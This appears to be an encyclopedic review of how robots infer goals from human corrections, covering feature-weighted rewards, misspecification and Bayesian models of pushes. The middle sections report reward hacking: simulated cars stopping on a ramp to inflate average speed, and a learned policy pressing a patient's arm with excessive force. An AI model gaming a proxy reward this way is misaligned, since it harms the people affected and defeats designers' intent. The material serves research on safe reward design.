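# Specifying a robot's goal through accumulated human corrections instead of a fixed reward

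## How a robot's goal is represented, and what a correction is

Learning from corrections is a family of robotics methods in which a robot works out its goal from the way people step in to change what it is doing. For most robots, an engineer writes a fixed reward function before the robot starts. This rule gives a number to each thing the robot might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest number. In learning from corrections, the reward function begins as a guess. When someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, objects aloud, or moves the laptop, the robot treats the intervention as evidence about what the person wants and revises the guess.

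The robots are mostly jointed arms that do chores beside people: carrying a mug, checking out groceries, fitting a leg to a chair.

### Paths, features and weights

A robot's state at any moment includes the angles and speeds of its joints and often the positions of the objects around it. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states from the start of the task to the end. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, define it this way, while Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, pairs each state with the action the robot takes there. The difference hardly matters for a robot moving a cup across a desk.

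A trajectory contains far too many numbers for anyone to say directly how good it is. Features cut it down. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as height above the table or closeness to a laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give each state x a short list of feature values φ(x), every one scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and add these up along the path to get the trajectory's feature totals, Φ(ξ). The weights, θ, say how much each feature counts. The reward of the whole trajectory is then a weighted sum:

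R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θ_NΦ_N(ξ)

A negative weight means the robot should keep that feature low. Some papers reverse the signs and use a cost function, which the robot minimises; the mathematics is otherwise the same.

The robot plans by searching for the trajectory with the highest score, ξ_r = arg max R(ξ; θ). An arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so the robot cannot score them all. Instead, a trajectory optimiser typically starts from one and keeps adjusting it until small changes no longer raise the score. A separate controller then moves the joints along the resulting trajectory.

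Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a desk with a laptop on it, and can take only three paths, to keep the arithmetic simple. Path A carries the cup high and close past the laptop. Path B follows a similar route, but lower. Path C stays low and keeps well away from the laptop. Each feature value below describes a whole path and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Path | Height above the table | Closeness to the laptop | Length | Score with weights (0, 0, −1) | Score with weights (−0.5, −1, −1) |
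|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.35 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.85 |

An engineer who only wants the cup to arrive quickly might set the weights to (0, 0, −1), so that only length counts. The robot would then pick A. The preferences of the person at the desk correspond to the weights θ* = (−0.5, −1, −1), which penalize closeness to the laptop as much as length, and height half as much. Under those weights, path A scores (−0.5 × 0.8) − 0.9 − 0.2 = −1.5, the worst of the three, and the person wants C. Roboticists call this kind of mismatch misspecification.

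Only the proportions between the weights affect the choice of path. Doubling all of them to (−1, −2, −2) doubles every score without changing the order of the paths. The robot therefore has to learn trade-offs, such as how much extra length is worth accepting to keep the cup a little further from the laptop. People rarely know these trade-offs as numbers. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) assume that the user has an unobservable scoring function. They expect the user only to be able to improve on a path the robot proposes, not to report scores.

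The weighted sum is an assumption, but it is less crude than it looks because designers can make the features as elaborate as they like. Jain and colleagues built features from the relations between the object in the gripper and the objects around it, so a robot can learn to keep a knife away from people or carry a heavy item around a fragile one. Somebody still has to supply these features beforehand. Mehta and Losey drop that requirement by training a neural network to score states directly, with the weighted sum as a special case. The weighted sum remains useful because the robot has only a handful of unknown numbers to estimate.

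### What counts as a correction

A correction is a human intervention that changes what the robot is doing because the person judges it wrong. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) divide it into two acts, in which the person first decides to step in, believing that the robot is failing or soon will, and then modifies its motion. Mehta and Losey store each correction as a pair, made up of the trajectory the robot was following and the snippet of motion with which the person replaced part of it. Wang and colleagues also record the moment of intervention, which separates the part of the robot's plan that the person allowed from the part they stopped.

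The definition depends on the person's judgement, which can be mistaken. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot looks more competent.

A correction also doesn't show how good the new motion is. Suppose the robot starts along path A and the person, worried about the height, presses the cup down so that the robot follows path B. Under the intended weights, B scores −1.35, which is better than A's −1.5, but path C is better still. Wang therefore treats a correction as relative evidence that the new motion is better than the one it replaced, though it may be well short of the best.

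A demonstration supports a stronger conclusion than a correction does, because the person guides the passive robot through the whole task and can, at least in principle, choose among all possible trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) compares many kinds of human feedback by treating each as a choice among options. If the robot took B for a demonstration, it would have to find weights under which B beats C as well as A. With the weight on length at −1, this requires a weight on closeness no stronger than −0.375, but the person's actual weight is −1. The robot would conclude that the laptop is hardly worth a detour, even though the push had nothing to do with the laptop.

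People often find it difficult or impossible to demonstrate path C. Jain and colleagues point out that a full demonstration on a many-jointed arm means setting the configuration of the entire arm at every moment, consistently in space and time. They compare this to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but almost anyone can say which of two results is more useful.

Choosing between search results is closer to a ranking, in which the person watches complete trajectories and puts them in order. The robot supplies the options, so if it shows A and B, the person can prefer B but can't propose C. A correction is mathematically similar to a ranking, since one can always write it as "the new path is better than the old one". But in a correction the person supplies the new path, and does so because they thought the robot's plan was bad enough to interrupt.

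A command such as "Keep the cup away from the laptop" makes sense before the robot's arm has moved, but it can be hard for the robot to work out which trajectories fit the words. Jeon and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to go into the water, which a robot could satisfy by never moving. The cup instruction becomes a correction if someone says it in protest when the robot is halfway along path A, because the speaker is then rejecting a particular trajectory. Jeon and colleagues use "correction" only for physical changes to the robot's configuration, and class spoken instructions and the off switch separately. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) extends the term to changes in the robot's surroundings. Its system replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable.

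A person may also bump the robot's arm by accident. The joint sensors may register the bump much as they would a deliberate push, but it doesn't reflect any judgement by the person. Losey and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. If a robot treats pushes as random, each push is equally likely whatever the person's weights are, so it provides no evidence for one set of weights over another. If the robot treats pushes as intentional, a given push is more likely under some weights than others, so it provides evidence about which weights the person has.

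Distinguishing intentional from accidental contact is a research problem in itself. Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, describe the usual sequence as detecting a contact, recognising what kind it is, and reacting. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, trained a neural network to recognise the kind of contact from estimates of the force a person was applying. Their robot arm yields to an intentional contact and moves away from the person after an accidental one. The network labelled about 90% of samples correctly for the person who had supplied its training data and about 82% for four new people, and it was less accurate on accidental contacts than on intentional ones. Those figures score each fiftieth of a second separately,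 so accuracy over whole contacts could be higher. Even so, a robot that learned from every contact it labelled intentional would probably treat some accidental bumps as corrections.

### Changing the motion, the policy or the goal

Suppose the push was deliberate and the robot recognises it as such. There is still the matter of what to change.

A robot's minimal response to a push is to yield to it. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for arms that people touch, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The person can press the cup down, but when they let go, the spring pulls it back up to path A. Because the plan has not changed, the person has to keep pressing until the task is over, and again the next day.

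A robot can go further and reshape the rest of its current path. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helping to take a computer apart failed to see an obstacle because something blocked its camera. A person tapped the arm, and the planner rerouted it around the obstacle to the goal. Changing only the motion seems right here, because the robot already had good reason to avoid obstacles but couldn't see this one. An intervention can be justified without being evidence that the reward function is wrong.

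Corrections can also change the policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *BEE* (2026) leaves such a model frozen and uses human corrections to limit how far additional training can move the robot's actions from what a person would do. This kind of training can make a robot much better at its task without producing an explicit statement of which features the person cares about.

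The remaining possibility is for the robot to change its goal, here the weights θ, and plan again. The change applies wherever the same features appear. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that, after a person moves it closer to one table, also travels closer to a second table that nobody has mentioned. In the desk example, a robot that has learned to put a strong negative weight on closeness to the laptop will still steer around it tomorrow, even from a different starting point and with the laptop somewhere else. A wrong inference applies just as widely. A bump from an elbow, mistaken for a correction, causes one odd movement under an impedance controller, but a robot that revises its weights in response may carry the mistake into every later task.

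### How the idea developed

Researchers inferred rewards from behaviour before they inferred them from corrections. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner could come close to an expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without necessarily recovering that reward. Both depended on examples of the task done well. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, required the user only to return something slightly better than what the system offered, and tested this on web search and film recommendation. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative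 Improvement*, applied coactive learning to robot arms, which used a correction to do better on the next attempt. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, presented in 2017, had the robot learn during the task. Each push shifted the weights, and the arm immediately replanned the rest of its path. People spent less effort and less time pushing this robot than one using plain impedance control on all three tasks tested, which were keeping a cup upright, carrying it nearer the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Later work has tried to get more information from the same pushes. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, interpret several corrections together instead of one by one. Wang, using 876 corrections from 120 people, learns from the motion just before each intervention as well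 as from what the person did next.

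## How a hand-written reward misses the intended goal

In the desk example, the engineer who counted only length sent the cup along path A, the path that the person at the desk likes least. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for this kind of failure. Write r for the intended reward and r̂ for the written one, and let J_r(π) be the total intended reward that a policy π earns on average. The best policy under the intended reward is π*_r, and the best under the written reward is π*_r̂. The written reward is misspecified in a given environment if

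J_r(π*_r̂) < J_r(π*_r)

Both sides are scores on the intended reward. In the desk example, the left side is −1.5 for path A and the right side is −0.85 for path C. The difference of 0.65 is the robot's regret.

The test concerns behaviour, so a reward with the wrong weights can pass it. If an engineer wrote the weights (−0.5, −0.4, −1), closeness to the laptop would count for less than half as much as intended. Path C would still score highest, at −0.79 against −0.81 for B and −0.96 for A, so the robot would do what the person wants. If the engineer wrote −0.3 instead of −0.4, B would score highest and the regret would be 0.5.

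Whether a hand-written reward misses the intended goal also depends on the environment. With the weights (−0.5, 0, −1), for example, a laptop has no effect on the reward. On a desk without a laptop, the robot picks B, and so would the person. If someone adds a laptop, the robot still picks B, but the person now wants C.

### Where the errors come from

A designer may leave a feature out, which gives it a weight of zero. If a car's reward counts progress but not passenger comfort, nothing in it favours gentle braking. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and collecting reward. They studied ten of the papers closely, checking each reward function against a list that included fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and effects on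 people outside the car. They judged that all ten lacked at least one item, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

Their results on trade-offs are harder to dispute. They compared the total reward for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with the total for a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed received the higher reward.

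Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives +10 for arriving, −90 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A trip that succeeds with probability p is worth 10p − 90(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.9. A car that crashed on fewer than one trip in ten would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per crash. By their rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. One of the papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. These calculations also count future reward in full, while nearly all the papers discounted it during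 training, so the trained cars may have behaved differently from what the calculations suggest.

Designers also replace an aim that is hard to measure or optimise with a convenient stand-in. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway joined by an on-ramp, with a learned policy controlling some of the cars and a model of human driving controlling the rest. The intended reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the written reward replaced commute time with average speed, a seemingly similar measure. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Those with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left the stopped cars unable to finish their commutes.

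A reward based on average speed can be higher when the ramp is blocked. If 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one is stopped on the ramp, the average is 28.5, even though the passengers in the stopped car never get to work. If that car merges and everyone slows to 28, the average drops to 28.

A hand-written reward can also leave a robot arm stuck. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022), the arm's planner minimised the straight-line distance to its target, as a stand-in for the length of the actual route. When an object is in the way, going round it can mean first moving further from the target, so the arm may stop short. The planner failed 6.4% of the time, partly because it searched only nearby motions; a wider search might have found a way round. A single sentence of correction from a person fixed 81% of the failures,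 and a second sentence raised that to 93%.

Finally, a reward can work in the setting where the designer checked it but fail elsewhere, as the weights that ignored the laptop did. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In their simulation, a reward based on speeds near the merge also made traffic worse overall.

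They tested nine faulty rewards in traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Five lowered the intended reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the only one that measured too narrow an area. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general ranking of these errors, but the results fit the desk example, where a weight could be far off before the robot changed its path. In four of the five harmful cases, the intended reward dropped suddenly as the network grew, so a designer who tested only a small network would have had little warning.

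### When an incomplete reward makes things worse

One might expect a robot to treat a feature missing from its reward with indifference, sometimes helping and sometimes harming it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that in some circumstances the robot will instead run the missing feature down. Their theorem has these premises:

1. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
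2. The attributes compete for limited resources. A constraint separates possible states from impossible ones, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to the limit.
3. The written reward rises with every attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L, and it never changes.
4. The robot optimises completely, pushing the written reward to its highest possible value, or up without limit if there is no highest value.
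5. For any level of utility (the person's own score for a state of the world), the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
6. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall very low before it reaches a floor.

The person can therefore end up arbitrarily badly off. For any level of utility, complete optimisation reduces utility to that level or below if the floor in premise 6 is low enough.

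The proof starts with all the possible states at or above the chosen level. By premise 5, one of these has the highest written reward among them. Taking a little away from an unmentioned attribute in that state and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one produces another possible state with a higher written reward. This new state must therefore be below the chosen level. A robot that optimises the written reward completely must then leave the acceptable states.

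Real robot tasks can break several of these premises. In the desk example, the features range only from 0 to 1, so no path can score below −2.5 under the person's weights. The loss is therefore limited to the harm a robot arm holding a cup can do, which may still include ruining a laptop.

The missing attribute also does not have to conflict with the ones in the reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and then measured their ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, lasted longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so they scored higher even though the reward did not include the game score.

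Robots also rarely optimise their reward completely. An arm's trajectory optimiser can stop short of the best path, and the smaller traffic networks merged politely because they hadn't found a way to score higher. This protection is fragile, since engineers keep trying to build better optimisers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of a highly capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes. It proves that, under its conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences, but that suitably limiting how hard the agent optimises can make an imperfect reward useful. The bound on information assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most about others in the same cluster. A robot's reward with three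 feature weights is much easier to specify, because each weight applies to every path.

### Hackable rewards

The definition of misspecification looks only at the best policy under each reward. A learning robot passes through many policies on the way there, and may never arrive. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare every pair of policies the robot might adopt. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

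J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to another can raise the written reward while lowering the intended one. If no two policies are related this way, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are all equally valuable to its owner. If the written reward mentions only the attic and bedroom, it leaves out a third of what matters but is still unhackable. If it mentions only the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning that one room than for cleaning the other two, which the owner would prefer. In this example, an omission is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the reward includes.

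This tolerance disappears once the robot can choose at random. The earlier weights (−0.5, −0.4, −1) rank the three paths in the person's order, C then B then A. If the robot tosses a coin between A and C, the toss is worth −0.875 on average under the written weights, worse than B at −0.81. Under the intended weights it is worth −1.175, better than B at −1.35. The comparison reverses because the gaps between the paths' values differ under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

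For a finite set of policies, by contrast, the second theorem states that there is always some other unhackable reward that still distinguishes between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem. If each policy is described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, the theorem fails when all these descriptions lie on one straight line, because any two rewards that distinguish the policies at all must then rank them in either the same order or exactly the reverse.

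The weights in the coin-toss example are hackable, yet a robot that picks the best path under them would do nothing wrong. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. They also point out that it applies to learned rewards as much as to written ones. A robot that has estimated its weights from a dozen pushes is still optimising an approximation, so learning the reward doesn't by itself remove the danger.

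### How people write rewards

The driving papers show finished reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how designers arrive at such functions. They surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field, mostly PhD students, design rewards this way for an hour each.

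The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple solution was to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise.

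Only 47% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy did the task in every layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, so more than a third of participants had written rewards that worked only in the easy layouts.

Around 83% of participants described choosing rewards by rating how good each situation was. One of them gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. This ranking looks reasonable, but the agent adds up reward over time. It could collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, while a trip to the food risked a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step, so the best policy under these rewards was to drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned that reward accumulates.

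The experiment used one toy problem with a one-hour limit, and professional engineers with more time might do better. Still, the participants were much better at judging which situation was preferable than at choosing reward values that would produce the right behaviour. Correcting a robot requires only the first skill.

More recent studies have tried to help designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reused the hunger-and-thirst task and had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions on behalf of somebody else. In some conditions, they could see a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories matched that person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes the score as promising but untested in realistic design work, and had another 11 practitioners tune weights from scratch in a more complicated environment, some with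 the score and some without. Both groups were small, and the score requires a human ranking of trajectories.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, go further by not having the designer choose the weights. Their process, meant for non-experts, starts with a plain-language description of the task, turns the objectives into measurable outcomes, and selects which outcomes to use as reward terms. It then fits the weights by asking a person to compare options.

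### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also used language models to write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a model proposes reward functions as computer code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated button-pressing task, and the resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The model then rewrote the best function after receiving statistics from its training run.

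These systems typically beat human-written rewards by a wide margin on benchmark scores, but the robots don't always behave as people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods and finds that none reliably produces behaviour that is both successful and natural on the harder tasks. One policy, trained in simulation to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

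Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 for assistive robots and 0.26 for humanoids. Only two people gave ratings, and both were involved in the project. However, scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place also scored highly on the benchmark's own hand-written rewards for walking and crawling, a finding that hardly depends on the ratings.

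The loop therefore speeds up reward writing but still needs a way to judge which behaviour is better. Some methods use the benchmark score, which is often another written reward. Others use a model to judge images of the robot, but a contact force of 3 kilonewtons may not be visible in an image.

### Testing and revising until it works

Designers can address much of this by training the robot, watching it, fixing the reward and trying again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards they surveyed, perhaps because designers had already fixed them through trial and error. Skalse and colleagues accept that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can typically patch any particular failure once somebody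 has identified it, but they doubt that anyone could list all the possible failures beforehand.

When a designer sees the car waiting on the ramp, decides that this is wrong, and revises the reward so that the car will merge, the new information about the intended goal comes from a person's objection to something the robot did. The same is true when someone pushes the cup away from the laptop. Knox and colleagues approve of revising a reward when watching the robot has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. They object to adjusting the numbers merely because a particular algorithm then learns better, which gives the robot no new information about the goal.

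Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for revising the reward. They let the person replace the written reward at regular intervals, each time mentioning the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each round then improves the person's situation, until the most important attributes matter equally. The guarantee requires a robot that sacrifices unmentioned attributes only when doing so improves the mentioned ones, and that changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the updates. If the robot may waste resources freely, the best available guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

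Revising a reward by hand is a slow way to deliver corrections, because the designer normally has to train the robot again to see whether a change worked. Even then, the designer may approve a reward that fails with a larger network, as the traffic reward did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also call manual revision ad hoc, and note that it takes expertise that many people who understand the task don't have. Their method repairs a written reward automatically from people's comparisons, while inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the goal.

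Designers can also replace a reward with a worse one. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards of 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had abandoned an earlier reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. With one algorithm, a participant's abandoned reward scored about 138,000 and the submitted one about 1,000. The process did not require participants to keep what was right about an old reward when they wrote a new one.

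## What a single correction reveals about the goal

When someone presses down on a robot's arm, the sensors register a force and the moment at which it arrived. To learn about the goal from these, the robot needs an observation model, an assumption about how likely a person with given weights is to make a given correction. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the correction to the weights:

P(θ | correction) ∝ P(correction | θ) × P(θ)

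P(θ) is the probability the robot gave the weights θ before the correction. The correction raises the probability of weights under which it was likely and lowers the probability of the others.

In the desk example, suppose the person presses the cup down from path A to path B while the robot is considering two possible goals. One is the person's actual goal, (−0.5, −1, −1). The other is (−0.5, 0, −1), the goal of someone who doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop. A person with either goal would prefer B to A. The robot starts with even odds on the two goals, so the odds after the push depend only on the observation model.

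### Four assumptions about a push

The strongest assumption is that the corrected path, ξ_h, is the best path of all:

R(ξ_h; θ*) ≥ R(ξ; θ*) for every path ξ

If the robot treated the correction as a demonstration, it would assume that B is the best path and rule out the true weights, under which C is better. That assumption fails whenever people settle for an improvement, as they often do. For corrections, Jeon and colleagues assume only that the new path is the best of those a single push could have produced. This accounts for limits on what people can reach, but not for a push that was hasty or too gentle.

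The Boltzmann model allows for imperfect choices. The person might choose any path, but the probability of each one rises exponentially with its reward. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for effort, which grows with the distance between the new path and the robot's own path, ξ_r:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp[R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²] / Σ_ξ exp[R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²]

The sum is over all the paths the person might have chosen (an integral for a real arm), and λ sets how much effort matters. Without the effort penalty, the person at the desk would choose B with probability 0.28, and somebody who doesn't care about the laptop would choose it with probability 0.38. The push therefore shifts the odds to 1.35 to 1 against the true weights. With an effort penalty of 0.1 for the short push to B and 0.9 for the long push to C, the probabilities become 0.37 and 0.44, and the odds fall to 1.18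 to 1. The robot still favors the wrong weights, but less strongly, because effort could also explain why the person stopped short of C.

Jeon and colleagues multiply the reward by a number β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better options. They derive this model by assuming as little as possible about the person beyond the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best. The calculation above used a β of 1. If β is 10 and there is no effort penalty, the same push is 118 to 1 evidence against the true weights. As β grows further, the model approaches the assumption that the corrected path is the best one. A robot that overestimates people's reliability will therefore draw conclusions that are much too strong.

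The model also fails if the robot is wrong about the person's options. If the person couldn't have dragged the arm as far as C, but the robot counts C as an option, it will wrongly infer that the person preferred B to C. Jeon and colleagues warn about this, since nobody observes the set of options directly. In the full version of their model, Losey and colleagues also assume that the person chooses a push as if the robot will behave perfectly from then on, but somebody used to arms that spring back might push harder or for longer.

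Summing over every possible path takes too long while someone is pushing on the robot's arm, so Losey and colleagues approximate the sum around the robot's own path, ξ_r. This gives a simple rule for updating the weights. The effort penalty drops out, and the robot learns only from the difference in reward between ξ_r and the corrected path, ξ_h.

A weaker assumption makes that comparison the whole of the model. The corrected path need only be better than the robot's:

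R(ξ_h; θ*) > R(ξ_r; θ*)

B beats A by 0.15 under both sets of weights, so the odds stay even. This is correct because the push had nothing to do with the laptop.

This assumption fails when people overcorrect, and Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* that it becomes harder to satisfy as the robot improves. Suppose the person wants the cup 20 centimetres above the table and considers errors in either direction equally bad. If the robot carries it at 30 centimetres, any downward push of less than 20 centimetres is an improvement. At 21 centimetres, the push must be less than 2 centimetres, which may be a finer adjustment than the person's hand can manage.

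Jin and colleagues therefore assume only that the push points in an improving direction. If u is the sequence of commands the robot is following and a is the change the person makes to it, the condition is

⟨∇R(u; θ*), a⟩ > 0

The gradient ∇R is the direction in which small changes to the commands would raise the intended reward fastest, and the push must lie within 90 degrees of it. Half of all possible pushes satisfy this condition, however close the robot is to the desired path. In the example, any downward push counts, even one that sends the cup into the table. Each such push restricts the weights to a half-space. If people sometimes push the wrong way, Jin and colleagues' method can average several pushes before each update, so that only the average has to meet the condition.

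The assumption that a correction starts in a direction that increases the reward has been described as less restrictive than the assumption that it produces a better path. That is true if the reward is shaped like a single rounded hill, where any push that ends higher up must also start uphill. But obstacles can give the reward several hills. If someone lifts the cup over the laptop to a clear space on the other side, the final path may be much better, even though the push first brought the cup closer to the laptop. That correction satisfies the better-path assumption but violates the directional one.

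With a weaker assumption, the robot also learns less from a push that was exactly right. If the person had moved the cup all the way to C and stopped there on purpose, a robot that uses only the direction of the push would learn nothing from where they stopped.

### From a brief push to a whole path

All but the directional assumption compare complete paths, yet a person usually touches the arm for only a moment. The robot has to work out the rest of the intended trajectory. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, treat this as finding the smallest change to the planned path that passes through the corrected point:

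minimise ½‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²_A, subject to ξ_h(t) = the corrected position, with the start and end of the path unchanged

The matrix A defines what counts as a small change, and its inverse determines how the correction spreads to the rest of the path. Suppose a path has five points, all 30 centimetres above the table, and somebody presses the middle one down by 10 centimetres. If A is the identity matrix, distance is Euclidean, and the smallest change that fits the correction lowers the middle point to 20 centimetres and leaves the others where they were. Jain and colleagues interpreted corrections this way. If A penalises changes in velocity, the neighbouring points move down too, by amounts that shrink steadily towards the two ends.

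| Height in centimetres | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Euclidean rule | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Velocity rule | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The total height drops by 10 centimetres under the Euclidean rule and by 20 under the velocity rule. The velocity rule therefore gives twice as much evidence from the same push that the person wants the cup low. The Euclidean path also has a sudden dip, which people are unlikely to want. If smoothness is part of the intended goal, the dip could make the "corrected" path worse than the original.

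Spreading a correction widely can also mislead the robot. If a box stands beside point 4, the velocity rule brings the cup closer to the box, and the robot may infer that the person wants that too. Zhang and Dragan also describe a bell-shaped rule whose adjustable width lets a designer choose how far the correction spreads. Losey and colleagues start from the force of the push instead of the corrected position, so a designer using their method must also choose how far a given force bends the path.

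Zhang and Dragan first compared the rules in simulated rooms, varying the number of object types and how many objects there were of each. Wide spreading worked better in simple rooms, while narrower spreading became more effective as the rooms filled up. The velocity rule did somewhat better than the Euclidean one overall, but not in cluttered rooms with many types of object.

They then asked 26 Berkeley students to teach a real arm to carry a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student used both rules, with up to five corrections for each. The velocity rule produced paths with lower cost, clearly in one of the two settings and marginally in the other, and students said its corrected paths better matched what they had in mind. Students who chose for themselves where to push ended up with lower-cost paths than those told to correct the point where the robot was furthest off.

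Zhang and Dragan had shown the students the ideal path beforehand, so everyone was aiming for the same known weights. The study tests how well a rule conveys a goal that people have just seen, and people with vaguer preferences of their own might push differently. The robot also had to use one rule throughout, although in the simulations the best rule seemed to depend on the room. Jin and colleagues avoid choosing a rule by learning directly from the push, and they criticise the intended trajectory as an extra step that can introduce its own errors.

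### What the moment of intervention adds

Two people could push a robot's gripper in the same direction from the same place, one as soon as the robot starts moving the wrong way and the other after several seconds of doubt. Under the observation models above, both pushes would count as the same evidence about the goal. Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a push gives extra information about the goal, which in their study is where the robot should put a block.

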